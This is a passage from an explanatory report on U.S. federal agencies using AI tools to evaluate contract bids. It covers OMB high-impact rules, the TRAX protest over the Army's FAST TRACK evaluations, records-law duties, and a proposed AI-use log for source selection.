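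Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. This exemption matters in source selection because even a small pilot can decide a real contract. People who interact with the AI should be able to opt out where possible, but the memorandum does not explain whether this includes offerors whose proposals go into a tool.

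### Whether a tool that drafts weaknesses is high-impact

Suppose the agency in the help-desk example had asked this question before giving evaluators the tool. The tool generates text, so it is AI under the memorandum. Its output, a draft weakness, feeds into the award decision. An award creates a binding contract and can be worth a great deal to the winner, so the legal or material effect is easy to show.

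It is harder to show that the award affects one of the interests OMB lists. Companies can qualify, because several items on the list refer to an "individual or entity". But winning a contract does not obviously count as access to a "program" or to "critical government resources or services". An agency could read those phrases broadly, and some purchases clearly affect safety or strategic assets, but an ordinary help-desk contract may not. Timm writes that there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact, because awards affect contractors and government spending. This is less certain than he suggests, because OMB's list does not include either of those effects as such.

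The agency must then decide whether the draft weakness is a principal basis for the award. In its memorandum, OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. OMB also wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision. A promise that people will make all final judgements, like the one from the Special Operations Command, is therefore not enough to keep a tool out of the high-impact category.

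An agency's better reply is that the tool only advises. George Mason University's article similarly distinguishes supporting a decision from making it. If evaluators read each proposal, write their own findings and use the tool only to look for points they missed, its output may have little influence on the evaluation. OMB recognises that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but the minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses. An agency can therefore accept that an advisory tool is risky and still deny that it is high-impact.

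Whether this reply is right depends on how evaluators use the drafts. In the help-desk example, the false weakness became a stated reason for paying a higher price, so the tool's output was a principal basis for the award, even though people made every decision. If an evaluator had found the correct figure on page 14 and deleted the draft, the output would not have influenced the award.

The agency has to classify the tool before it knows whether evaluators will treat its drafts only as advice. In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners followed AI recommendations more often when a written rationale came with them, which is a reason not to assume that drafts will remain advice. The case for the label is even stronger for a compliance checker that removes proposals nobody then reads. For a tool that drafts weaknesses, it is sensible to apply the minimum practices even if it is arguable whether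 the tool meets the legal definition. The memorandum encourages agencies to identify further risks, and testing the tool costs little compared with repeating a competition.

The VA says that its procurement tools offer "automated compliance checks" and can draft and analyze procurement documents. According to Timm, the department had no independent review, continuing monitoring or operator training for this use because it had not classified the use as high-impact.

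Timm also cites a June 2026 report in which the VA's inspector general criticised the department for treating its chatbot, VA GPT, like a search engine and failing to label it high-impact. The report's title limits it to clinical use. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes medical diagnosis and treatment but not contract evaluation, so the criticism does not automatically apply to source selection. The classification depends on how people use the output, so the same chatbot can be high-impact in a clinic but not in a contracting office. GSA's compliance plan does label face matching for Login.gov, a public sign-in service, as high-impact.

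### Unofficial use by evaluators

Inventories and notices can cover only the uses an agency knows about. Evaluators may also use AI without approval, a practice often called shadow AI. An evaluator might paste part of a proposal into a public chatbot, or use an approved office tool for an evaluation task that nobody has authorised. Either use can put a false weakness into the evaluator's notes, and using a public chatbot also risks sending the company's confidential information outside government systems.

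Some evidence suggests that agencies lack the controls to prevent unapproved AI use. Timm reports that in May 2026 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found weak governance of approved AI uses and warned that poor inventory controls increased the risk of shadow AI. In July, the Health and Human Services inspector general announced an audit of that department's AI governance. These reviews concern AI across each department, and Timm gives no figure for how often evaluators use unapproved tools on proposals.

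Contractors' lawyers have suggested signs that an evaluator used AI. National Law Review mentions sudden changes of style, odd formatting and text in an evaluator's notes that resembles a prompt. A leftover prompt would be fairly strong evidence that someone used a model, although it would not show that the finding was false. A change of style is much weaker evidence, because several people usually write an evaluation report, and a factual mistake is weaker still.

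A strict ban could make unofficial AI use harder to detect without ending it, because evaluators would have a reason to hide it. Approving tools lets the agency train evaluators and test the output. To find out how evaluators actually use AI, an agency would have to ask them about individual competitions or check the tool's usage records for those competitions.

### Whether to tell offerors in advance

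No FAR provision, Defense Department rule or GAO decision appears to require agencies to tell offerors that evaluators will use AI. Timm argues that OMB's memoranda require civilian agencies to disclose high-impact uses in the solicitation, but M-25-21 contains no such instruction for proposal evaluation, and M-25-22 deals with buying AI products. An agency could also argue that the FAR already lets it keep its rating method private and that its choice of software is part of that method.

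Agencies have meanwhile asked contractors to disclose more. Sample solicitation language from the Department of Commerce (2026) requires vendors to report their use of AI in a quote and any human review of the result. A vendor that omits this information may become ineligible for award. In June 2026, GSA proposed a clause that would require disclosures from contractors that use generative AI to perform their contracts. Timm objects that the clause puts no matching duty on GSA.

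The Commerce language also lets officials run AI-detection software, "preferably agency approved", on a vendor's quote, which is a use of AI on a proposal. Because approval is only preferred, officials could use a detector that the agency has not vetted. If the software wrongly labelled a vendor's own writing as machine-made, an official might conclude that the vendor had hidden its use of AI and reject the quote.

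If a solicitation disclosed AI use, companies could raise confidentiality concerns before submitting a proposal. They would also be more likely to ask at the debriefing how far AI contributed to the evaluation, as Burr & Forman suggest they do. Under the Special Operations Command's *Part 5652*, a solicitation already lists the support contractors involved in source selection, and submitting a proposal counts as consent to share it with them. The command could name an AI tool and its supplier in the same place.

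The main drawback of disclosure is that it gives offerors more reason to tailor their proposals to the AI tool. National Law Review already advises contractors to assume that evaluators use summarising tools and to organise their proposals accordingly. Clear headings and precise terms also help human readers. An agency can discourage more harmful tactics by disclosing which tasks the tool performs without publishing its prompts.

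A notice that the agency "may" use AI gives offerors little to act on, and agencies could add one to every solicitation whether or not they use AI. In the help-desk competition, the agency could have said that a model would draft possible weaknesses under the technical factor and that an evaluator would check each draft against the whole proposal. Alder could then have asked who checked the claim about its response time, and the agency would have needed an answer.

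## Protests that alleged AI evaluation: Salient CRGT and TRAX

At least two companies have claimed in bid protests that an agency used AI improperly to evaluate proposals, and neither has proved it. GAO dismissed Salient CRGT's claim without deciding it. In TRAX's case at the Court of Federal Claims, the Army had to produce AI-written evaluations of the competing proposals, but TRAX could not link them to any error in the findings it challenged.

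Salient CRGT alleged that part of the Defense Department had used AI instead of human employees to evaluate bids. GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned in a decision dated 5 January 2026, according to Washington Technology. GAO generally treats an argument as abandoned when the agency has answered it and the protester's later comments do not address that answer. The dismissal therefore does not establish whether the agency used AI, or whether GAO would have objected if it had.

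TRAX's claim was easier to test because it concerned one particular weakness, which the Army had already admitted was a mistake.

### The competition at White Sands

In May 2025 the Army asked companies to propose engineering support for tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Defense Department's largest open-air land test range. The contract could last five and a half years. Three companies submitted proposals, including Southwest Range Services, a joint venture that already held the existing contract, and TRAX, which had a similar contract at Yuma Proving Ground.

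Mission capability was the most important factor, followed by past performance and then small business participation. Together, these three were significantly more important than price. Of mission capability's two subfactors, management and staffing was significantly more important than continuity of operations, which covered the handover from the old contract to the new one. The table shows the results, which GAO took from the Army's decision document.

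| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Mission capability overall | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
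| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The selection authority saw no meaningful difference between the two companies in past performance or small business participation, so the tradeoff was between mission capability and price. Both companies had the same overall rating for mission capability, but he concluded that Southwest Range's was worth a price about 7 percent higher than TRAX's. He cited details of Southwest Range's strengths and the greater weight of the factors other than price.

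GAO's decision gives the price difference as $29,379,878, which is $40 more than the difference between the two prices in the table. Anyone typing up figures could make that mistake. It is a useful comparison for TRAX's claim because an error in an official document does not by itself show that a machine made it.

### The mistaken weakness

In the solicitation, the Army asked offerors how they would realign the existing contractor's staff without interrupting services. Its evaluators gave TRAX a weakness for proposing to do this by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX objected that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section described no such approach. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness.

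A language model could produce this error. If a tool retrieved the passage about mirroring without its context, it might present the passage as TRAX's answer to a question that the proposal answered elsewhere. A human misreading is also plausible, because the weakness seems to be a distortion of something in the proposal rather than an invention. An evaluator working from notes could make the same mistake, especially if she remembered the word and forgot where she had read it.

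GAO agreed with the Army that the mistake had not prejudiced TRAX. The selection authority had listed the weakness when he set out both companies' results, but his explanation of why Southwest Range was better discussed its strengths and did not mention TRAX's weakness. The weakness also fell under the less important subfactor. The counts in the table support GAO's conclusion. Without the weakness, TRAX would still have had one significant strength to Southwest Range's five, and four ordinary strengths to Southwest Range's four.

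GAO reasoned the same way about past performance. TRAX argued that the Army had wrongly credited Southwest Range with contracts that related companies had performed. GAO did not decide whether the Army had erred, because the disputed contracts had little or no influence on the selection decision. The selection authority's comparison discussed only Southwest Range's existing contract and TRAX's work at Yuma. On both points, GAO used the selection authority's written explanation as evidence of what had influenced him.

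This method can miss influence that nobody wrote down. A selection authority who reads that only one of two proposals has a weakness may think less of that proposal, even if he later justifies his choice on other grounds. GAO also did not discuss whether TRAX's rating for continuity of operations would have risen from good to outstanding without the weakness. A higher rating would probably have made little difference, because TRAX's overall rating for mission capability was already outstanding and Southwest Range would still have had more significant strengths.

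TRAX also alleged that Southwest Range had a conflict of interest because its staff might test products made by its owners' affiliates. The Army assigned a contracting officer from the existing White Sands contract to investigate. She obtained declarations from company officers and a list of the affiliates' deliveries to the Defense Department, then had range staff check whether any of those products were tested there. The staff found no evidence that Southwest Range had tested any of them. GAO requires "hard facts" to support such an allegation and found that TRAX had only disagreed with the Army's conclusions.

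GAO denied the whole protest on 14 May 2026. TRAX had made its AI allegations by then, but GAO did not discuss them, as the court later noted.

### TRAX's complaint

TRAX asked the Court of Federal Claims to order a new evaluation and a new award decision. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which TRAX called the weakness an apparent "classic AI hallucination" that cited things its proposal did not contain. TRAX also alleged that nobody on the evaluation board had checked the weakness before the board's report went to the selection authority.

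TRAX had only indirect evidence for this. The Army had not explained how the mistake happened. It said that the selection authority had not used AI, but according to TRAX it "refused to say" whether the board had. TRAX argued that the board's use was critical because the selection authority had simply adopted the board's findings. A false finding could have reached him that way, but the Army's silence about the board's use of AI was not evidence that AI wrote this weakness.

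TRAX extended the argument to Southwest Range's strengths. GAO had found reasonable support for them in the proposal, but TRAX complained that the Army's record did not show whether a board member or the Army's AI tool had identified them. The complaint therefore covered both a false finding and findings that might be true but had no known author.

TRAX based its prejudice argument on price. Washington Technology quotes TRAX's claim that, given the $29.4 million premium, there was "a reasonable possibility" that removing the weakness could have changed the award. A large premium helps a protester because the selection authority needs a bigger technical advantage to justify it. But the selection authority had justified this premium without mentioning the weakness, which made prejudice harder for TRAX to show. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, expected the Army to argue that any mistakes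 had not changed the outcome.

### The FAST TRACK test

The lawsuit brought out details of an experiment the Army had run during the competition. The Army had assigned an analyst to test whether an AI platform called FAST TRACK could help in future source selections. The analyst used it to generate evaluations of the three proposals for the White Sands contract.

FAST TRACK stands for "Fostering Acquisition Streamlining through Technology, Rapid Automation, and Contracting Knowledge", according to the U.S. Army's *S3COE team adopts FAST TRACK tool for better source selection efficiency* (2025). Two visitors from the Army's contracting office at Detroit Arsenal demonstrated it at Rock Island Arsenal on 23 July 2025, and a source selection support team there adopted it. FAST TRACK is very probably the platform in the TRAX case, since the name and purpose match. Published accounts of the case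 do not identify the platform's underlying model or give the analyst's prompts.

According to the National Law Review, the government initially told the court that the evaluation board had viewed only one of the three AI evaluations and had found it "not useable" and not a "reliable tool". The government also claimed that the analyst had generated the evaluations only after the board finalised its own, and that they "never entered into the contract file". If all this had been correct, the experiment could not have affected the award.

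The government then filed further declarations, which are written statements made under penalty of perjury. They revealed that the AI evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two members of the evaluation board. The evaluation that the government first mentioned must therefore have been the third offeror's, which means all three AI evaluations had reached people working on the award.

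The Army established facts carefully in its conflict-of-interest investigation. The investigating officer asked the companies for information, then checked their answers with people who knew the work. If the Army had investigated FAST TRACK in a similar way, starting with a list of everyone who had received its output, it would probably have found the wider distribution before the government gave its first account to the court.

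### Why the AI evaluations belonged in the record

The government argued that the AI evaluations did not belong in the administrative record. The court disagreed, citing the evaluations' relevance, their timing and who had seen them.

The AI evaluations were relevant because the analyst had "generated [them] specifically to reflect the comparative merits of the proposals" and because TRAX claimed that AI had introduced errors into the Army's findings. A demonstration with invented proposals would have shown the court what FAST TRACK could do, but not how the Army had judged TRAX.

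The court doubted that the analyst had generated the AI evaluations only after the board finished its work. The AI and final board evaluations of one offeror overlapped, which suggested that the board might have had the AI text while it was still writing. This inference is reasonable, but overlap alone can't prove which text came first. The analyst could have given the board's text to the tool, or both texts could have repeated language from the proposal. Dated files would be better evidence of the order.

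The court's last reason was that officials had seen the AI evaluations. The entire board had met to view the evaluation of the third offeror. The contracting officer and two board members had received the evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range, and the court found that sufficient. TRAX did not have to prove that those officials had studied the evaluations or agreed with them.

### Consideration and reliance

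Much of the government's argument depended on the board's low opinion of the tool. The court answered that whether the board found the output usable or reliable "has no bearing on whether it was considered". This distinguishes considering an AI output from relying on it. Officials consider an output when it is before them during the evaluation, and they rely on it when it shapes their findings.

In the help-desk example, the evaluator might open the tool's report on Alder, see the claim about next-business-day service, find the four-hour promise on page 14 and delete the claim. She would have considered the report without relying on that claim. If she copied the claim into her notes instead, she would have considered the report and relied on the claim. The report belongs in the record either way, because an official had it in front of her while judging the proposal.

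Whether the agency considered a document is a better test of what it must produce than whether it relied on the document. If an agency could withhold every document it denied relying on, it would in effect be judging its own denial. In TRAX, the government had described the AI evaluation of the third offeror as unusable. Because the court had both that document and the board's evaluation, it could compare them, and it found multiple passages that were nearly identical, sentence for sentence.

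This test may make agencies reluctant to try new tools, because even a failed experiment can become evidence in a protest. They can avoid most of the problem by trying tools on proposals from completed competitions. If an agency has to use live proposals, it can keep the tool's output away from everyone involved in the award. Either precaution would also improve the experiment, because the human evaluators could not draw on the AI's findings.

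The ruling covers AI evaluations that officials considered and that are relevant to the protester's specific allegations, so a company with only a general suspicion of AI use may still get none of them. The National Law Review cautions that the ruling does not entitle protesters to every AI-related document in a procurement or require agencies to preserve or produce every AI analysis.

### Why TRAX still lost

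The near-identical passages are strong evidence that text was copied between FAST TRACK and the board's evaluation of the third offeror, but they do not show that any of it was false. Correcting that evaluation also would not have changed the comparison between TRAX and Southwest Range, on which TRAX's case depended.

The passages could still have helped TRAX indirectly, since a board that copied AI text about one company might have done the same with the others. The court could check this because it now also had the AI evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range, and it found only minimal overlap between them and the board's evaluations of those companies. Some conclusions were similar, but the court did not accept that as proof that AI had corrupted the evaluation. Two careful readers who apply the same criteria to the same proposal should often reach similar conclusions.

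TRAX also failed to trace any error in the findings it challenged to the Army's use of AI, and it did not show why relying on AI would have undermined the award decision. The court held that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance, according to another National Law Review article. Federal News Network notes that no specific acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI in bid evaluation, so a protester cannot win simply by showing that evaluators used it.

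This outcome is also evidence about the mirroring weakness. If FAST TRACK's evaluation of TRAX had contained the same mistake, TRAX would have had strong evidence for its claim and good reason to point it out. TRAX did not trace an error to AI, which makes it less likely that FAST TRACK was the source. However, an evaluator could have taken the idea from the AI evaluation and reworded it, or used a different tool that nobody disclosed. The hallucination claim is therefore unproved, but the court's ruling does not establish that a person made the mistake.

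Comparing texts usually catches copied sentences but often misses borrowed ideas. An evaluator who reads "slow response to faults" in an AI summary and later writes that an offeror "may leave users waiting" has copied no phrase, yet the summary may be the only reason she wrote it. To show that influence, a protester would need other evidence, such as the evaluator's earlier notes or a false detail that appears in both the summary and the evaluation but not in the proposal. A shared false detail would be especially persuasive because the evaluator would be unlikely to make the same error independently.

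Even if TRAX had proved that AI wrote the weakness, it might still have lost. It would still have had to show prejudice, and the selection authority had explained his decision without relying on the weakness. The court could have disagreed with GAO about prejudice, but it would have had the same explanation to consider.

### Whether possible AI use should reduce deference

TRAX also wanted the court to give the challenged findings less deference because AI might have produced them. In its complaint, TRAX argued that the court's deference extends to agency judgement and discretion, "not algorithms".

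Courts defer to evaluators partly because the evaluators have read the proposals and understand the work. If an evaluator pastes a finding into a report without reading the passage it describes, nobody has exercised the judgement that courts normally defer to. The protester will also struggle to prove this, because the agency holds nearly all the evidence. The government's first account of the FAST TRACK test was incomplete, so this concern is more than theoretical.

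The court refused to reduce its deference to the Army on the basis of possible AI use, because TRAX had not shown why any reliance on AI independently undermined the Army's findings. This was reasonable, since a court can check a finding against the proposal and the solicitation regardless of who drafted it. A finding that is accurate, relevant and properly explained is not wrong because a model helped with the first draft. TRAX's approach would also have rewarded speculation, since a protester could get closer scrutiny of almost any evaluation by alleging that someone had used a chatbot.

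The court did not require the Army to prove, for the findings TRAX challenged, that a human had "meaningfully reviewed and stood behind" the AI's output. Ira Rushing of the law firm Tully Rinckey had used those words before the ruling, when he told Federal News Network that agencies would have to prove this. The lawsuit did bring out information about the Army's use of AI, as Rushing expected, but through the further declarations and the additions to the record rather than through discovery, the process in which parties demand evidence from each other.

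The court's answer is most convincing for a case like TRAX's, where the protester's evaluation shared little text with the AI's. The question is harder if a protester's evaluation consists largely of AI sentences that no evaluator can explain. The National Law Review suggests that such a protester may have a viable challenge without proving that AI caused a specific error, because the record would not explain how evaluators reached their ratings. This is a prediction by commentators, not the court's holding, but it rests on the ordinary duty to document an evaluation. A protester making this argument would not need to address deference to algorithms.

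### What the ruling leaves undecided

The court did not have to decide how much evidence proves improper reliance. The clearest case would be a false statement that appears in the AI's output, then in the board's report and finally in the selection authority's reasons for paying more. Real cases will often be less clear, because an evaluator may correct half of an AI-written finding, or the selection authority may refer to a competitor's "lower risk" without naming the false weakness that made the competitor seem less risky.

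The case also did not test what happens when a selection authority uses AI to compare proposals. The Army said its selection authority had not used the tool to evaluate them. The independent judgement rule in FAR 15.308 applies to the selection authority, not the evaluation board, so a protester whose evidence concerns only the board may find the rule hard to use. That protester would probably do better to argue that the board's findings were unreasonable or undocumented.

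A more pressing gap is that the court did not decide what consequences an agency should face if it discards an AI evaluation that its officials considered. TRAX obtained the AI evaluations because the Army still had them. The Special Operations Command's notice describes an AI system whose report data "is not saved", so in a protest over that system, the court might have nothing to add to the record. In its commentary on shadow AI, the National Law Review expects contractors to bring challenges over missing prompts and outputs, and it also expects disputes about whether an evaluator had permission to use AI and whether the agency should have told offerors.

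The decision does not bind GAO or other judges of the Court of Federal Claims. GAO did not decide the merits of Salient CRGT's or TRAX's AI claims, so an agency cannot safely assume that GAO would distinguish consideration from reliance as the court did. The agency can reduce the risk by treating AI evaluations as part of the protest record at both GAO and the court.

The ruling makes some debriefing questions more useful for losing companies. The National Law Review suggests asking whether anyone generated AI reports on specific proposals, when, and who received them. A company that asks only whether the agency "used AI" may get the kind of answer the government first gave in TRAX, when it excluded a tool that officials had tested and disliked. Even with better questions, Chvotkin expects agencies to "tell you a little bit, but not a lot".

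David Timm, the protest lawyer who counted AI uses in the civilian inventories, expects more of these protests as AI tools cause errors in procurement. He also warned that contractors will find their claims harder to prove if agencies do not comply with the White House rules on AI, according to Washington Technology. The TRAX ruling gives some support to both points, because protesters now have a better argument for obtaining AI evaluations but must first learn that the evaluations exist.

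### Possible sanctions over the government's account

The court publicly reissued its opinion on 22 September 2026. On 5 October, it issued a separate order seeking more information about the government's declarations, the National Law Review reports. On 8 October, Lyskawa (2026), in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions*, reported that a judge of the court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions over factual misrepresentations about the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. The two reports may well describe the same order.

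An order of this kind lets attorneys respond before the judge decides whether to sanction them, so it does not mean that sanctions will follow. Government lawyers depend on agency staff for much of what they tell a court. The attorneys may have known that the AI evaluations had reached more people, failed to ask, or passed on a mistaken answer in good faith. These possibilities differ greatly in seriousness, and the public reports do not show which happened. There appears to be no public report yet of the judge's decision on sanctions, and it is unclear whether TRAX has appealed.

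The possible sanctions show that an agency can defeat a protest over AI and still expose its lawyers to sanctions over how it described the tool's use. The Army's lawyers had to reconstruct the FAST TRACK test after TRAX sued. A list of who received the AI evaluation, made the week of the test, would have answered the court's question. The possible sanctions do not support the hallucination claim, because a misleading account of who received an AI evaluation does not show that the evaluation caused an error.

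## What the evaluation record should show about AI use

Agencies lose protests over inadequate evaluation records even when nobody has mentioned AI. In January 2026, GAO and the Court of Federal Claims each ruled against a defense agency whose evaluators had not tied their findings to what the companies proposed. AI makes this mistake easier to make, because it can produce a fully worded finding before any official has looked for the proposal passage that supports it.

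### Two awards undone by thin records

GAO's *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026) concerned an order, priced at about $815 million, for intelligence analysis at US Central Command. Nine companies gave oral presentations, which the Defense Intelligence Agency recorded, instead of written technical proposals. The agency planned to choose the best technical proposal with a fair price, and picked General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT). Two losing companies, SOS International (SOSi) and Amentum, protested.

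SOSi had the same "high confidence" rating as GDIT, but with one criticism. The evaluators wrote that SOSi had cited experience with CENTRIXS, an obsolete classified network, in answering a question about video systems. SOSi denied this. GAO listened to the recording and found no mention of the network in that answer. SOSi had named it once, in answer to a different question, as an example of a network it could help maintain. The agency never cited that remark or any other part of the recording, and GAO doubted that the remark would have supported the finding.

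The mistake resembles the mirroring weakness in the TRAX case, but here the official who chose the winner cited the finding as a reason for the decision. Without it, SOSi and GDIT would have had equal ratings and no negative findings, so GAO resolved the doubt about prejudice in SOSi's favour.

Amentum's complaint involved the evaluators' false criticism that its training programme made no "mention of intent to upskill" the existing workforce. Amentum talks about upskilling within the first five minutes of the recording. GAO rejected Amentum's argument that upskilling was an unstated criterion, but found that the evaluators had praised GDIT and criticised Amentum for broadly similar training plans. GAO could not tell whether the proposals differed or the evaluators had read Amentum's more strictly.

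GAO sustained both protests. It recommended that the agency reevaluate the proposals, make a new decision, document both adequately, and end GDIT's order if another company wins. GAO also recommended that the agency pay both protesters' costs, including reasonable lawyers' fees.

In the other case, *Eleit Technology v. United States*, the evaluators had recorded almost no reasons. Perry (2026) explains in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* that the Army had promised to choose the quotation with the greatest overall benefit and to give technical merit more weight than price. Its five evaluation worksheets mostly repeated the definition of an "acceptable" rating. They listed no strengths or weaknesses and did not identify which parts of either company's quotation earned the rating. The winner had cited experience far older than the solicitation's five-year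 limit, and the worksheets did not show whether the evaluators had counted it.

The court blocked the order. *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract* (Setty, 2026) appears to cover the same case and adds that the protester had a "substantial chance" of winning under a proper evaluation. Both competitions used simplified ordering procedures rather than FAR Part 15, but neither forum accepted this as an excuse for missing reasons.

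The two failures call for different remedies. In the first case, the agency needed a pointer to the minute of the recording that supported each finding, and an evaluator who looked for that minute would probably have discovered the error. In *Eleit*, the Army needed reasons, and even a complete record of how a model produced the words "meets requirements" would not have supplied them. *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs*, an article from the government-contracts publisher PubK, predicts that the first successful protest over AI evaluation will probably depend on an agency's failure to document its decision.

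### The fields of an AI-use log

An AI-use log records what an evaluator gave a tool, what the tool returned, who saw the result and what they did with it. The table lists eleven fields, and its last column shows an entry for the invented help-desk example. In this version, the evaluator checks the false weakness instead of copying it.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for Alder's proposal |
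|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Which model wrote this, and had the agency tested it? | Agency document assistant 3.2, model version of 4 May 2026 |
| Settings | What else could have affected the answer? | Randomness 0; retrieval on, eight passages; web search off; new chat |
| Prompt | What did the evaluator ask for? | "List strengths and weaknesses under the technical factor, with page references." |
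| Exact files supplied | What did the tool receive, and was it current? | Alder's technical volume, final version, with file fingerprint; extracted text and retrieved passages attached; no solicitation |
| Full output | What could officials have read? | Nine items, saved whole. Item 6: weakness for "next-business-day response to reported faults (p. 22)" |
| Time | Did the output come before officials formed their own views? | 9 June 2026, 10:42. Evaluator A had filed her own notes on 8 June |
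| Operator | Who can explain the session? | Evaluator A |
| Recipients | Whom could the output have influenced? | Evaluator B, by email, 9 June, 11:05 |
| Evaluator's decision | Did she accept, change or reject the item, and why? | Rejected item 6 because page 14 contradicts it |
| Proposal passage checked | Which text supports that decision? | Page 22 covers staff training. The table on page 14 promises a response to every fault within four hours |
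| Final wording | What entered the board's report? | No weakness for response time. Evaluator A sent Evaluator B the correction on 9 June |

The first eight fields describe a session with the tool, so an evaluator needs to complete them only once per session, and software can fill in most of them. A person must complete the last three for each item in the output. If an evaluator changes a draft, the log should show the tool's wording beside the final wording, so that a reader can see whether the evaluator corrected a fact or only polished the sentence.

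A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different code, so the agency can later prove which version the tool received. A file name can't prove this because two versions of a proposal often have the same name. The record should also include the extracted text and retrieved passages, which help show where an error began. If the table on page 14 is intact in the extracted text but missing from the retrieved passages, retrieval probably caused the error. If the table is scrambled in the extracted text, the error began before retrieval.

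The entry also shows that Evaluator A didn't upload the solicitation. She may not have noticed that this left the tool to infer what the technical factor covered, so the board should check the other eight items for relevance as well as accuracy.

The time and recipients fields record the answers to the two questions that gave the government trouble in the TRAX dispute. The recipients field is also useful before award. In the help-desk example, Evaluator B has already read the false weakness, and Evaluator A can warn him only because she knows he received it.

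The final wording should include the finding's number from the board's report, so that a reader can trace it in both directions. An agency could then answer a complaint like the one from TRAX, reported by Defense One (2026), about strengths with no known author. The agency would still have to defend each strength on its merits.

### What records law already requires

No procurement rule or decision appears to require a log with these fields, and the minimum practices in M-25-21 do not include one. But the Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of decisions and essential transactions, in enough detail to protect the rights of the people affected.

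The government's acting chief records officer sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* on 21 August 2026 (Fischer, 2026). Under this guidance, whether AI material is a federal record depends on whether the agency used it for official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, stored it in agency systems, controlled it, or must keep it for legal or business reasons. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record.

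A prompt is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own system and officials circulate it or use it for more than personal convenience. An output is likely to be a record if the agency saves it and uses it for official business. The National Archives does not count unused query results as records, nor audit trails that an employee keeps only to refresh her memory.

Each agency decides whether particular AI material is a record. The guidance gives the example of an agency that requires staff to save the prompts they used to search for documents in response to a public request, because the agency may later have to explain the search under oath. A contracting office could require staff to save the prompts they use in a source selection for the same reason.

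*Evaluator Working Papers and Notes* (Edwards, 2023) quotes FAR text that requires the contract file to contain "a complete history of the transaction" and to supply essential facts if someone sues. The FAR overhaul has begun since then, so an agency should check the wording in its current deviation.

Agencies can more easily make mistakes with the rules on deletion. They may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) covers two kinds of short-lived record. Transitory records are generally useful for less than 180 days, and agencies do not need them to meet legal or financial obligations. Intermediary records help create a later record, and agencies may destroy them once that record exists.

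The schedule covers only records that "do not document significant decisions or actions", and the copy that the Department of Energy updated in August 2026 has the same limit. The choice of a contractor is a significant decision, and an AI draft that shaped a finding helps to document it. An official could easily misread the second category as permission to delete every AI draft on the day the board signs its report. The official might also delete the uploaded files, since the National Archives counts files waiting for upload to a system as intermediary records.

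The guidance also offers a safer rule for text that the board adopts, which is that a report created with AI has the same retention period as any other report of its kind. It is less clear how long an agency must keep a draft that the board rejected. An agency should settle this in writing before a competition begins, because a contracting officer who decides afterwards to discard a draft may appear to be destroying evidence.

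### Rejected outputs and failed trials

The records guidance leaves out an AI output that nobody acts on, but under the TRAX ruling the court may want that output if officials considered it. An agency could therefore delete an output without breaking the Federal Records Act and then be unable to produce it when a court wants to see it. The guidance does not cover preserving evidence for litigation.

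The Army's FAST TRACK evaluations would probably count as records under both tests, because they had circulated among officials. The tests differ most when an evaluator working alone queries an AI tool, reads the answer and closes the window. The table compares current law with what the log would add.

| Material | Current legal position | What the log would add |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a finding | The agency must document them | The passage the evaluator checked |
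| AI text copied into the board's report | Probably a federal record, with the same retention period as the report | The prompt, files and original wording |
| Output that officials circulated and then rejected | Probably a federal record, and part of the court's record if considered and relevant | The recipients and the reason for rejection |
| Output that one evaluator read and discarded | Probably not a federal record, though a court may find that she considered it | A saved copy and the reason for rejection |
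| Output that only the supplier holds | May fall outside both records law and public-access law | A copy in the agency's own system |

In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) criticise the narrow definition and argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they do not create records of their AI interactions. In source selection, that concern is strongest when an evaluator works alone, because no colleague can later say what the tool produced.

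Rejections are also useful to the agency. A log in which evaluators rejected 30 of 100 drafts, with a page reference for each, is good evidence that people reviewed the tool's work. If they accepted all 100 within ten minutes, the log is evidence that they didn't. The agency can also count how many rejected drafts were false and how many were true but unimportant, which would give it the tool's error rate on the proposals it receives.

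An AI trial on live proposals should have an entry in the evaluation record from its first day. The entry should state the trial's purpose, who ran it and who must not see the results. If one of those barred from seeing the results receives one, the agency should add that person to the list of recipients the same day.

### Records in a supplier's hands

Many AI tools run on a supplier's computers, and the supplier may hold the only copy of a conversation. The National Archives does not necessarily consider an agency to have received information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains. It does consider the information received if an official downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official use.

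A similar question arises under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request agency records. According to the National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?*, no reported federal appeals decision directly addresses chat histories. Courts ask whether an agency created or obtained the material and whether the agency controls it. Usage logs, retention settings and the ability to export conversations are evidence of control. The case that FOIA applies is weaker for material that only the supplier holds, since FOIA generally does not require an agency to obtain private records it never acquired.

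An agency cannot assume that the supplier will still have the conversation when a protest arrives. Mondaq's *Ephemerality And Managing Records In The Age Of AI* warns that suppliers often do not keep key information by default, or keep it in forms the customer cannot easily control. The Special Operations Command's notice describes a tool of this kind.

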